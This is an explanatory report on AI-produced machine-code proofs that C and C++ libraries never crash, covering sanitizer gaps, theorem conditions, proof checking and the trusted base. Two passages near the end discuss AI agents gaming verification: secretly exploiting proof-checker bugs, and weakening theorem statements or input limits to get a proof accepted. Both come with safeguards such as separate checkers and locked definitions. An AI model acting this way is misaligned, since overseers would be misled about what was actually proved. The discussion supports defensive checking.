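A proof that rules out stack exhaustion needs a limit on how many calls can be unfinished at once. The developers of cJSON had written that limit into the parser. For cpp-httplib, a C++ library for web clients and servers, Claude had to derive a limit by proving, at the machine-code level, that the height of a tree from the C++ standard library grows only logarithmically with the number of entries.

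C++ programs often store named values, such as the parameters in a web address, in a sorted collection called a map. The standard library usually implements a map as a tree in which each node has up to two smaller trees below it. A simple function for freeing such a tree calls itself for both:

```cpp
void free_tree(Node *t) {
    if (t == nullptr) return;
    free_tree(t->left);
    free_tree(t->right);
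    delete t;
}
```

The function finishes the left side before it starts the right, so the number of unfinished calls depends on the tree's height, not its total size. If an attacker could make the tree grow as one long chain, its height would equal its size. At 200 bytes per call, a chain of about 42,000 entries would fill an 8 MB stack. In a simple search tree, an attacker can produce such a chain by sending names in alphabetical order.

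The standard library prevents this by rebalancing the tree after each insertion. The usual design is a red-black tree, which colours every node red or black and maintains two rules:

- A red node never has a red node directly below it.
- Every path from the top to an empty place at the bottom passes the same number of black nodes, *b*.

The second rule means that the top *b* levels of the tree must be full. A tree with *n* nodes therefore satisfies

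> *n* ≥ 2^*b* − 1, so *b* ≤ log₂(*n* + 1)

Because of the first rule, at most half the nodes on the longest path are red when the top node is black, as these trees require. The height *h* is then at most twice *b*:

> *h* ≤ 2 log₂(*n* + 1)

An input smaller than 64 MB has fewer than 2²⁶ bytes, or about 67 million. Even if every byte produced its own entry, *n* + 1 would be at most 2²⁶, and the height would be at most 2 × 26 = 52. Freeing the tree would need at most 53 nested calls, including the one that reaches an empty place. At 200 bytes per call, they would use at most 10,600 bytes of stack. A chain with the same number of entries would need more than 13 GB. Doubling the number of entries in the balanced tree adds at most two levels.

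The formula is in textbooks, but Claude could not just cite it, because the theorem is about particular instructions. A proof has to show that the compiled insertion code maintains the rules. An empty tree satisfies them, so if every insertion preserves them, every tree the program can build by inserting entries satisfies them too. Each insertion may recolour several nodes and move whole subtrees, and the proof has to follow the pointers through all the cases. If the program also deletes entries, the proof has to show that the deletion code preserves the rules too.

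This proof shows that the balancing code, which is part of the standard library, is functionally correct. The no-crash theorem for cpp-httplib is a weaker statement about the whole program and does not mention trees, but proving it requires some limit on their height.

### Low-level errors that the checks miss

Besides logic bugs, the property wholly or partly excludes some memory and arithmetic errors. "Not stated" in the table means that the published accounts do not settle whether the property forbids that failure.

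| Error | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an address with no memory | Covered | The program gets a fatal signal |
| Overflow into a poisoned zone | Covered | ASan stops the program |
| Overflow that always lands in another live object | Not covered by ASan | The shadow bytes allow the access |
| Use after free, before the memory is reused | Covered | The block is still poisoned |
| Use after free, after the memory is reused | Not covered by ASan | The block is no longer poisoned |
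| Failed assertion | Covered | Applies only to assertions in the compiled program |
| Stack exhaustion | Covered | The program gets a fatal signal |
| Overflow inside one object | Not covered by ASan | UBSan can catch some cases |
| Read of uninitialised memory | Not covered | Neither sanitizer tracks which bytes have a value |
| Signed integer overflow | Not stated | Depends on which UBSan checks were on |
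| Unsigned integer overflow | Not covered by standard UBSan | C defines the result |
| Memory leak | Not stated | Depends on whether the program checks for leaks at exit |
| Slow input | Not covered | The program still exits |
| Data race | Not covered | The model has only one thread |

**Overflow inside one object.** ASan puts its poisoned zones between objects and can't put them between the fields of a C structure, because other code relies on where those fields are. Consider this one:

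```c
struct user {
    char name[10];
    char is_admin;
};
```

Writing to `name[10]` changes `is_admin`, which could turn an ordinary user into an administrator. The structure has 11 bytes, so its second shadow byte is 3. For a one-byte write at index 10, ASan calculates 2 + 1 = 3 and allows the write because the result is not greater than 3. UBSan can catch the error if the code uses `name[i]` directly, because the array's type includes its length of 10. If the program passes `name` to another function as a plain pointer, that function normally has no record of the length, so neither tool detects the error.

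**Uninitialised memory.** A program may read memory that belongs to it before storing anything there:

```c
char reply[10];
reply[0] = data[0];
write(1, reply, 10);
```

The program sends one byte of real data and nine bytes left over from earlier work, which might include part of a password. ASan allows this because every access is within bounds. Another tool, MemorySanitizer, looks for this error, but it can't be combined with ASan in the same program. The no-crash theorem still limits the consequences, because it would be false if a leftover value could lead to a crash in the model.

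Proofs of this kind often omit information leaks. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports Rocq proofs, written with AI agents, that xv6, a small operating system for teaching, does not crash. The proofs don't show that one process can't read another's data or that every process keeps making progress, and a kernel could fail at both while satisfying the no-crash property.

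In an **integer overflow**, a number becomes too large for its type and may wrap around to a small one. Runtime Verification came across an example in Linux kernel code that calculates the size of an image buffer by multiplying the image's bits per pixel, width and height, then dividing by 8. The calculation uses signed 32-bit numbers. For an image 16,384 pixels wide and 8,192 high, with 32 bits per pixel, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps to 0. The calculated buffer size is then 0 bytes, although the image needs 512 MB.

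Runtime Verification found no way to cause an invalid access in the code it examined. If a similar mistake in a verified library caused one, ASan's checks would normally make the theorem false. But the checks wouldn't make it false if the library only returned the wrong size to its caller. The caller might then allocate too little memory and overflow it, which the proof doesn't cover.

C leaves signed overflow undefined, so UBSan can treat it as an error, but developers choose which UBSan checks to use. Compiler settings can also change what the code means. The kernel's developers use a setting that makes signed numbers wrap predictably. When Runtime Verification first compiled kernel code without that setting, the compiler optimized a calculation differently.

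**Memory leaks.** A program leaks memory when it loses track of a block without freeing it. EconoTimes and Lim and colleagues do not list leaks among the forbidden failures, but a leak large enough to use up the program's memory budget during a single run could still cause a failure that the theorem covers. A small leak has no visible effect because the verified programs process one input and exit, and Linux then takes back all their memory. By contrast, a server that leaks 1 KB per request loses 8 GB after about 8 million requests and may eventually fail. ASan often comes with a leak detector that runs when the program exits, and a theorem about a program that includes the detector could forbid leaks as well.

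**Slow inputs.** The property sets no useful limit on running time, so an input that keeps a server busy for hours doesn't violate it.

**Data races.** The proofs cannot rule out data races, in which threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) interfere by using the same memory. If two threads each add 1 to a counter that holds 5, both may read 5 and write 6, losing one addition. If the counter records how many users an object has, the program may then free the object too early. EconoTimes reports that the model used in the proofs has a single thread, and OpenNET lists multithreading among the risks that the formalisation leaves out. A proved library could therefore still corrupt memory when two threads of a web server call it at once.

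## The machine, the input limit and the other conditions of the theorem

The no-crash theorem holds under six conditions, most of which EconoTimes lists. Few people who use these libraries meet all six.

| Condition of the theorem | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| RISC-V processor | x86 in most PCs and servers, ARM in phones |
| Linux process as the model describes it | A real Linux system, Windows or macOS |
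| One thread | Often several threads |
| One static file that includes the musl C library | A program that loads glibc and other libraries when it starts |
| Fixed memory budget | Whatever memory the machine has free |
| One input smaller than 64 MiB | Inputs of any size, and often many of them in one run |

If a condition fails, the program may still be safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A larger input or a second thread can expose a bug in the same compiled file, and a different processor requires another compiled file.

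### The input limit

Lim and colleagues and EconoTimes give the limit as 64 MB, which strictly means 64,000,000 bytes. The exact limit appears to be 64 MiB, which is 2²⁶ or 67,108,864 bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of different inputs below that limit is about

> 256^67,108,863 ≈ 10^161,600,000

This matches Anthropic's figure of 10 to the power of 161.6 million. With a limit of 64,000,000 bytes, the exponent would be about 154.1 million.

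OSS-Fuzz has made trillions of test runs, usually on inputs under about 1 MB. Trying every possible file of five bytes takes about 1.1 trillion runs, and trying every file of six bytes takes 281 trillion. The comparison is a little unfair to fuzzing, because a fuzzer doesn't choose files blindly, and a library rejects most of those 10^161,600,000 inputs as nonsense after a few steps. The difference in size matters more in practice, since some bugs need a large file:

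```c
uint32_t need = 100 * size;  /* 100 bytes of output per input byte */
char *out = malloc(need);
if (out == NULL) return 0;
```

The variable `need` has 32 bits, so it wraps around when 100 × `size` reaches 2³². This first happens with a file of 42,949,673 bytes, for which the program allocates only 4 bytes to hold more than 4 billion bytes of output. A fuzzer that only tries files under 1 MB will never trigger this bug. But the bug makes the theorem false, so Claude could not have completed the proof without fixing it.

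The same code with 64 in place of 100 first wraps at 67,108,864 bytes. The theorem would be true because all smaller files are safe, but a file one byte longer than the longest it covers would corrupt memory.

Lim and colleagues describe the limit as a parameter. Raising it means regenerating the specification and repeating the proof. Many steps should still work, because showing that a loop stays inside its array often doesn't depend on the file's size. Other steps use the limit directly. With a limit of 1 GiB, for example, the bound on the height of the tree in cpp-httplib would rise from 52 to 60, which is harmless. But a library that stores lengths as signed 32-bit numbers can't represent 2 GiB, so a high enough limit might make the theorem false for that library.

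The theorem also covers only one input per run. A server may pass thousands of files to a library without restarting, and some libraries keep data between calls, such as a cache of fonts. If a malformed file left a pointer to freed memory in that cache, the crash would come only when a later file used it. The theorem doesn't rule out this bug, because the verified program exits after one input. A fuzzer could find it, because fuzzers usually call the harness many times in one process.

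### Memory, the operating system and threads

EconoTimes mentions a fixed memory budget without giving its size. The size affects what the theorem means for code like this:

```c
char *copy = malloc(size + 1);
copy[size] = '\0';
```

The programmer forgot to check whether `malloc` returned `NULL`. The theorem can still be true if the model's memory budget is so large that this call always succeeds. On a device with less memory, the call may fail, and the program will usually crash on the next line. With a smaller budget, the call would fail in some of the model's runs, and trying to prove the theorem would expose the mistake.

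Linux often lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has. When the memory runs out, Linux kills a process, which may be working correctly, and no proof about a library can prevent that.

A real process is also less isolated than one in a simple model. Another program can send it a signal or change a file that it is using. For example, some libraries map a file into memory and read it like an array. If another program then shortens the file, accessing the removed part kills the process, even if that position was valid a moment earlier.

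The restriction to one thread excludes possible stack overflows as well as the data races described earlier. Usually, only a program's first thread gets the full 8 MB of stack. With musl, each additional thread gets 128 KiB unless the program sets a larger size. At cJSON's limit of 1,000 levels of nesting, that is about 131 bytes per level, and the parser normally makes two nested function calls at each level. A server that parses JSON in one of these threads could therefore run out of stack on a text that the first thread handles easily, even if no other thread interferes.

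When threads do share data, the method of proof fails, because each step assumes that memory stays as the previous instruction left it. For example, a program that checks a list's length and then reads an entry is safe only if no other thread shortens the list in between. Many libraries tell programmers not to use the same object in two threads at once. If a program follows this advice and the library has no hidden shared data, there is little reason to expect new memory errors other than those caused by the smaller stack, though the theorem does not establish this.

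### Why the proof is about compiled code

Claude could have written proofs about the libraries' source code instead. Such proofs rely on a mathematical description of the C language. They are usually shorter and apply to every processor that has a correct compiler, but they require people to trust the compiler and any code in the finished program that the proofs don't cover.

Compilers make mistakes, which *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines as a threat to zkVMs, systems that produce a cryptographic proof that a compiled program ran according to its instructions. If the compiler mistranslated the source, the proof can be valid but describe a program nobody meant to run. The researchers took known bugs in LLVM, the toolkit behind the Clang and Rust compilers, and gave an AI agent up to four hours per bug to write Rust code that the bug affected. For each bug, the agent built two Rust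 compilers that differed only in whether they had the fix, compiled the same source with both, and worked out the correct output independently. The researchers kept only the bugs they could confirm by running a Rust program.

A compiler can also remove a safety check without making a mistake:

```c
if (p + len < p) return -1;  /* meant to catch a huge len */
```

The programmer expects `p + len` to wrap around to a small address when `len` is huge. C leaves the result undefined in that case, so the compiler may assume that the addition never wraps and delete the check. Someone reading the source could easily believe that the check protects the code after it, but a proof about the compiled file has to use the instructions in that file.

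The compiled file also contains the code that runs before `main`, the memory allocator and the supporting code for the sanitizers. If `malloc` handed out the same block twice and this led to a crash, the theorem would be false, even though the mistake would be in musl rather than in the library. Leip gives two more reasons for working with compiled code: machine instructions are simpler to describe than a programming language, and the description also works for programs in other languages and for hand-written machine code.

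Compiler errors can still weaken the theorem. ASan detects an overflow only if the compiler puts a check before the memory access and ASan's own code poisons the right bytes. If either step goes wrong, the overflow may not stop the program. The theorem would remain true of the compiled file, but it would rule out fewer memory errors than a reader expects.

The main drawback of this approach is that each theorem applies to only one file. The two approaches could be combined using CompCert, a verified C compiler, because a proof about the source then carries over to the compiled program on each processor that CompCert supports. But CompCert doesn't compile C++, which rules out libraries like cpp-httplib.

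### Faults outside the proved code in lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. They also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 GiB returns the original. This is a proof of functional correctness, but only for the Lean source code.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had Claude attack the program in 2026. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up if it learned that the code was verified. Using tools that included ASan and UBSan, Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and made 105,823,818 test runs. It found no memory errors in the code that the agents had written in Lean, but it found two faults in places the proofs didn't cover.

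The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, a body of C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime allocates *n* + 24 bytes, because it needs some space for its own records. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is

> (2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime then reads file data into a 23-byte block as if the block had room for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the overflow if its header lists the compressed data's size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

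The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code tried to allocate as much memory as the header specified, so a tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the size in the header with the actual size of the file.

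Either fault would make a no-crash theorem false if the theorem covered the complete compiled program with a harness that opens ZIP files. Claude would have run into both while trying to prove it. Lean-zip's own theorem rules out wrong output, which a no-crash theorem does not. The same pattern of faults appeared in 2011, when researchers tested CompCert with random programs and found bugs in an unverified part that processes the source code first, but none in the verified optimizations.

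### What carries over to x86 and ARM

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, in a sentence that Leip quotes, that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM, with dynamically linked glibc. Their theorems do not apply to those programs. They would apply indirectly if someone could also prove a link between the verified file *B* and the file *B′* that people really run:

> For every run of *B′* on an input, some run of *B* on that input ends in the same way.

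Since *B* always exits normally, *B′* would then do so too. A correct compiler nearly provides this link, because it makes both files behave as the source code prescribes, but it falls short for two reasons.

C leaves some choices to the processor and operating system. This function looks up a byte in a table:

```c
static const int value[256] = { /* one entry for each byte */ };
int lookup(char c) { return value[c]; }
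```

On RISC-V and ARM Linux, a plain `char` ranges from 0 to 255, so the function is safe. On x86 it ranges from −128 to 127, so a byte of 200 becomes −56 and the function reads memory before the start of the table. A safety proof for the RISC-V version therefore carries over to ARM, but the x86 version has the bug even if the proof and the compiler are correct. The operating system can also matter. A `long` has 64 bits on 64-bit Linux but only 32 on Windows, so a calculation that doesn't wrap on Linux may wrap on Windows.

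Compiler correctness also doesn't cover code whose behavior C leaves undefined. The sanitizers catch many such operations but not all. A variable the programmer forgot to set might contain a harmless value in every RISC-V run and a harmful one on x86.

Claude's bug fixes carry over best when a library is recompiled, because they change the source code. General arguments about the algorithms, such as the bound on the height of a red-black tree, also carry over because they hold on any processor. The steps that use these arguments need new proofs, since registers, addresses and the size of each function's stack frame all change. These changes won't always affect the conclusion. With 8 MB of stack, cJSON has more than 8,000 bytes for each of its 1,000 levels, so a somewhat larger frame on x86 makes no difference.

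Replacing musl with glibc affects much more of a proof like cJSON's, because so much of it is about musl. Proofs about how musl allocates memory or prints a number don't apply to glibc's different code. Claude could use the old proofs as a guide to the new ones, but nobody has reported how much work that would save.

Google DeepMind's work on Signal shows that ARM programs can be verified. Chaudhuri and colleagues verified unmodified code compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit version of ARM, which nearly all current phones use. They needed a separate description of that processor's instructions, and their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof.

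Dynamic linking poses a different problem. A theorem can refer to the exact bytes of a static file, but a dynamically linked program loads the C library from a separate file when it starts, and a system update can replace that file without changing the program. Linking glibc statically doesn't easily solve this. According to an article on Linux compatibility by JangaFX, a visual-effects software company, glibc loads extra modules while a program runs, for tasks such as looking up host names and checking users' identities, and its developers don't officially support static linking.

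A theorem for dynamic programs could instead state what the C library must do, for example that `malloc` must return either `NULL` or an unused block of at least the requested size. The theorem would then cover every C library that meets the requirements, and updating glibc would not invalidate it. But somebody would still have to prove that each version of glibc meets them.

### Zellic and V12's proof for x86

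Eight days after the announcement about the 123 libraries, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof that covers two of the differences, the processor and the C library. Leip says that, to the team's knowledge, it is the first published machine-checked proof about the complete run of a static x86 program built with glibc. The team had started in mid-September and used AI models with guidance from human experts.

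The Lean model describes a single-threaded program on 64-bit x86 Linux. The proof covers the program's run from the moment Linux loads it, through glibc's start-up code, to the system call that ends the process. During the run, the program allocates memory, reads input and writes output. The theorem still permits a crash during start-up.

Start-up is difficult because glibc contains several versions of common functions and chooses among them according to the processor. The `strcmp` in musl has 14 instructions and compares one character at a time, while the version glibc chose on Leip's machine has 316 and uses AVX-512, a set of x86 instructions that process many bytes at once. Start-up calls `strcmp`, so the team had to deal with all this before the program's own code began.

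Comparing many bytes at once also makes the safety argument harder. A text may end in the middle of a block, so the function can read past the end. The processor allows this if the extra bytes are on a page that the program may use. For a block of 32 bytes that starts at address *a*, with pages of 4,096 bytes, the whole block is on one page if

> *a* mod 4,096 ≤ 4,064

The code needs a separate method for blocks that start near the end of a page, and a proof has to cover both methods. The simple loop in musl never reads past the final zero byte, so it doesn't need a second method.

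The theorem depends on several assumptions about the machine:

- The processor is the same model as the one in the team's virtual machine. On another x86 processor, glibc might choose a different `strcmp`, which the proof doesn't cover.
- Linux either provides no vDSO, a small library that it normally places in every process, or provides exactly the version on the team's test system.
- Linux never refuses the program's requests for more memory.
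- Nothing outside the process interferes with it.
- Nobody has changed glibc's optional settings, known as tunables.

The theorem assumes a much narrower range of processors than "x86" suggests, and a company's servers often contain several generations. The assumption about memory excludes failed `malloc` calls, which a proof may have to cover when the memory budget is limited. Leip calls the release a research preview, and it contains proofs about a few programs rather than a large collection of libraries. Its model also requires static linking, so it doesn't yet cover the dynamic linking that most Linux programs use for glibc.

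## What the proof checker checks and what people must check

Rocq's kernel can confirm that Claude's proof of a theorem is valid, but people have to check that the theorem describes a real processor and covers something a user of the library cares about.

| Part of the result | What it contains | Who checks it | What an error would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The steps that lead to the theorem | Rocq's kernel | The kernel rejects the proof, and Claude has to try again |
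| Specification | The no-crash template, the input limit, and the compiled program with its harness | People, by reading it | The theorem is true but covers less than it seems to |
| Machine model | What each RISC-V instruction and Linux system call does | People, by reading it and testing it against real machines | The theorem is true of a machine that doesn't exist |

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean. It consists mostly of the specification, the machine model and Rocq's kernel, and does not include the proof itself.

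### How Rocq's kernel checks a proof

This is a Rocq proof of the earlier claim about the corrected `half` function, that the position in the table is always below 2:

```coq
Lemma position_ok : forall n,
  0 <= n < 4294967296 -> n / 2147483648 < 2.
Proof.
  intros n H.
  apply Z.div_lt_upper_bound; lia.
Qed.
```

The command `intros` takes an arbitrary *n* in the allowed range. `Z.div_lt_upper_bound` is the theorem in Rocq's library that *a* / *b* is less than *q* if *b* is positive and *a* is less than *b* × *q*. Applying it leaves two facts to prove, that 2,147,483,648 is positive and that *n* is less than 4,294,967,296. `lia`, a tool for simple arithmetic, proves both.

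These commands build a proof object, which records every rule and earlier theorem that the argument uses. At `Qed`, the kernel checks that object. If a bug in `lia` produced an invalid one, the kernel would reject it. With the faulty divisor, 2,147,483,647, `lia` would have to prove that *n* is less than 4,294,967,294. That is false for the two inputs that cause the bug, so no tool could produce a valid proof object.

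The same check makes it safe to use tools that Claude wrote. Claude produced about a billion lines of Rocq during the project, and the checked result has about 180 million, which is why Keles and OpenNET give such different totals. Tools written by Claude generated more than half of the lines. A bug in one of them could waste time, but the checker would still reject an invalid proof.

Checking one proof takes between 30 minutes and several hours of processor time. On one processor core, checking all 239 would take about 5 days at 30 minutes each, or about 40 days at four hours each. A machine with 64 cores would cut the 40 days to about 15 hours if the work divides evenly. A person reading 180 million lines at one line per second, without stopping, would take almost six years.

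### Does the length of a proof matter?

A typical proof from this project is ten times as long as the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem. A mathematician would be right to distrust an argument of that length written for human readers, because readers get tired and skip steps. But Rocq's kernel checks every step by the same rules and rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid.

Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, all that matters about the proof is that it exists. Langley adds two practical exceptions. Someone has to adapt the proof when the code changes, which is easier if it is well organised, and a very complicated proof can make the checker use enormous amounts of memory. These problems make long proofs harder to maintain and check, but no less reliable.

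The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. If a bug lets an invalid step through, a person is unlikely to trigger it by accident, but an AI model that tries millions of ways to get a proof accepted might be more likely to find it. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants spiked briefly that year, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might secretly exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

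The usual protection is to check the same proof with several independently written programs, since they are unlikely to share a bug. A public comparison includes 36 checkers for Lean. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, that has a formal proof of its own correctness, and people used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rocq has fewer independent checkers. Its separate program for rechecking compiled proof files shares much of its code with the kernel, so some bugs would affect both.

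### Hidden assumptions and altered statements

A proof can be valid and still rest on something nobody has proved. Suppose Claude had trouble with `sprintf`, the function that cJSON uses to print numbers, and wrote this (with invented names):

```coq
Axiom sprintf_safe : forall x, bytes_written (sprintf x) <= 25.
```

An axiom is a statement that Rocq's kernel accepts without proof. With `sprintf_safe` as an axiom, the rest of the cJSON proof could use it as if it were a theorem. If the axiom were false, the conclusion might be false too, even though every step would be valid.

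The Rocq command `Print Assumptions no_crash` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including any theorem whose proof the author left unfinished. Some axioms are harmless, such as the common one that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. But an axiom about `sprintf` would be a reason to reject the proof.

Other assumptions can be harder to find. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, reviewed the published Lean proofs about SP1, a zkVM that runs RISC-V programs. The blog post in which SP1's developer announced the proofs listed the usual assumptions, including the correctness of Lean's kernel and of a translation of the official RISC-V specification. It also listed less usual ones, such as the correctness of the mechanism that connects statements about different parts of the system. An announcement like this is a useful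 guide, but the proof files determine what is assumed. The reviewers went through the code to catalogue what it assumed and what it proved.

An AI agent could also change the theorem. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. It might reduce the input limit from 64 MiB to 64 bytes, or change the definition of a normal exit to include a crash. People can prevent this by keeping the definitions in files that the agent can't edit and checking the finished proof against them:

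```coq
Definition result : no_crash_statement cjson_program := claude_proof.
```

The kernel accepts this line only if `claude_proof` proves exactly that statement about that program. Someone also has to recompile cJSON and its harness and confirm that the result matches the bytes in `cjson_program`.

The grader in Theorem's earlier project, lf-lean, checked for both added assumptions and altered statements. Keles reports that comparator is becoming the standard tool for doing this with Lean proofs. Press accounts of the OSS-Fuzz project don't report which axioms its proofs use or how the grading worked. Anyone can run `Print Assumptions` on the public proofs and compare their statements with the template.

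### True theorems that establish nothing

Some theorems are true only because they never apply. Suppose the no-crash template covered every run that begins in a valid starting state, with this definition:

```coq
Definition valid_start s :=
  stack_pointer s mod 16 = 0 /\ stack_pointer s = 1000008.
```

The first condition is reasonable, because RISC-V programs on Linux expect the stack to start at a multiple of 16. But 1,000,008 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 16, so no state meets both conditions. With no runs to consider, the theorem would be true of every program, including one that crashes on its first instruction.

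AI models make mistakes like this when they translate mathematics into formal statements. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave a model the deliberately false step that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false step became a provable theorem.

A harness can empty a theorem in a different way:

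```c
if (size < 2) return 0;
if (data[0] != 'P' || data[0] != 'N') return 0;
parse_image(data, size);
```

The programmer meant to skip files that don't begin with `PN`, but wrote `data[0]` twice. A byte can't be both `P` and `N`, so the harness always returns before it calls the library. The theorem covers every input below the limit, but it would still be true if `parse_image` always crashed.

Both mistakes have simple tests. To test the assumptions, someone can prove that at least one run satisfies them, for example by running the model on a small file. To test the harness, someone can replace the library call with `abort()`, which always crashes. If Claude can still prove the theorem, the harness never reaches the library.

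The project's results are good evidence that the shared template is not empty. Claude found hundreds of bugs, had to patch some libraries before it could finish their proofs, and left other targets unproved. With an empty template, it could have proved the theorem for every target without patching anything. These results don't rule out a mistake in an individual harness.

### Whether the model matches the machine

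For the theorem to apply to a real computer, every run that is possible there must also be possible in the model:

> Runs(real machine, *B*, *x*) ⊆ Runs(*M*, *B*, *x*)

The model may allow runs that can't happen on a real system, which only give Claude more cases to prove, but leaving out a real run is dangerous. For example, if the model's `read` call always returned as many bytes as the program asked for, the theorem would not rule out a crash that happens only when Linux returns fewer.

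A mistake in the model's description of a single instruction could undermine much of the result. ASan marks one kind of poisoned zone with the shadow value −6, which has the same bits as the unsigned byte 250. The RISC-V instruction `lb` loads this byte as −6, while `lbu` loads it as 250. ASan's check always reports an error when the shadow value is negative. If the compiler used `lb` for this check but the model described `lb` as if it were `lbu`, the shadow value would be 250 in the model. The check compares the shadow value with a sum that is at most 7 + 8 = 15, so in the model it would never report an error for that kind of zone. Claude could then prove the no-crash theorem for some libraries with ordinary buffer overflows. The mistake would affect all 239 theorems because they share the model.

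A tester could quickly expose this mistake by loading the byte 250 with `lb` on a real RISC-V processor and in the model, then comparing the results. Other instructions have too many possible inputs to try them all. Adding two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so testers have to rely on random values and extreme ones such as 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential fuzzing, which runs a model and the real system on the same generated inputs and looks for differences. Testers can also compare the model with RISC-V's official formal model.

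Press accounts don't report how Theorem tested its RISC-V model, so the model is the least certain part of the result. Claude found buffer overflows while attempting the proofs, which is some evidence that the model treats such errors as failures, although Claude could have noticed them by reading the code.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes the testing in a project where every function needed its own model. AI agents translated functions from CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean line by line. They tested each translation against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A function counted only after a second agent had reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed.

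One of the functions calculates how many numbers are in a range, and its C code contains an assertion that the step between them is not zero. In the Lean copy, every proof assumes that the step is not zero, but the no-crash theorem would require proving it.

As with lean-zip, a fault just outside the proved code can affect users. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a bug in libcrux, its formally verified cryptographic library. The bug was in a low-level layer that gives the rest of the library access to special processor instructions. It caused the library to produce wrong outputs, even though the verified algorithms were in a different layer.

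### How large the trusted base is

Keles argues that formal verification is itself hard to verify. Anyone can check a bug report by running the failing input and watching the program fail. A proof makes a claim about every input, and a mistake in the definitions, the model or the proof assistant could invalidate all of it. Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler or model a programming language, but Keles considers this a small part of the problem. The trusted base is "still huge" because it includes descriptions of the processor and Linux processes, both of which need further checking.

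Leip is more positive and calls the reduction in the trusted base dramatic, but the two make different comparisons. Leip compares a proof about compiled code with one about source code, which needs a larger model and a correct compiler. Keles compares the compiled-code proof with a bug report, which almost anyone can check.

Google DeepMind's work on Signal has 26,000 trusted lines, which gives an idea of how much people must check. Chaudhuri and colleagues had one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. A reader who spent ten seconds on each trusted line would need about 72 hours, and a careful audit would take much longer. That is a lot of work for one library, but a small team could do it. Press accounts of the OSS-Fuzz project don't include a count of trusted lines. Its processor model can be fairly small, because RISC-V's basic 64-bit instruction set has only about 50 instructions,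 and its Linux model needs to cover only the system calls that these programs make.

Sharing the model also makes checking it more worthwhile. If 239 theorems each had their own 10,000-line model, people would have to read 2.39 million lines. With one shared model they would read 10,000, and every error they fixed would improve all the theorems. But an error they missed would also affect all of them.

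### Naming the property and the program

Keles would like people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and say which properties they verified, and of what. Experts used to understand the phrase well enough. When someone called seL4 or CompCert verified, others assumed the properties were substantial, because the work took years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other researchers also reviewed these systems and built on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine in the same way.

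For cJSON, a description that follows this advice might be:

> On every input smaller than 64 MiB, this RISC-V build of cJSON, called through this harness, exits normally in this model of a single-threaded Linux process.

"Claude verified cJSON" is shorter, but a reader could take it to mean that cJSON parses JSON correctly. Anthropic's summary is closer to the long version because it refers to security properties in the libraries' compiled code. According to the headline of Smith's article, Claude verified the libraries themselves. Keles credits Anthropic and Theorem with stating the limits of their proofs and what the proofs rely on, so the criticism applies more to other people's descriptions of the project than to the announcement.

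### Whether the hard part has moved to specifications

Tolmach and Klaus see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. They distinguish two problems: a model may not match the code, and a specification may not express what people want.

AI models have done badly both at describing programs formally and at translating mathematical statements into formal language. Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, implements an algorithm called Raft. Claude largely reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. In a separate study, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in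 Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

The OSS-Fuzz project largely avoids the first problem, because nobody has to write a model of each library. The theorem refers to the bytes of the compiled program, so Claude can't leave out an error path or replace the library's algorithm with one from a textbook. People still need to check the model of the processor and Linux, but they can do this once because the proofs share it.

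The project also has less to specify because it proves a weak property. Tolmach and Klaus use a queue shared by several threads to show how many decisions a stronger property can require. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the queue must return items in order, which operations other threads can interrupt, and whether memory allocation can fail. The no-crash template doesn't require a definition of a correct queue, and the shared model uses the same assumptions about threads and memory for every library.

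Other groups also report that people now spend their time on definitions. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main human bottleneck was producing the trusted definitions and theorem statements. Most of the time went into rewriting Claude's definitions until they were readable enough for people to compare with the original research paper. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, which covers the cryptographic library used in Windows, people review the formal versions of the standards and the main properties, while AI agents write the proofs and the intermediate steps.

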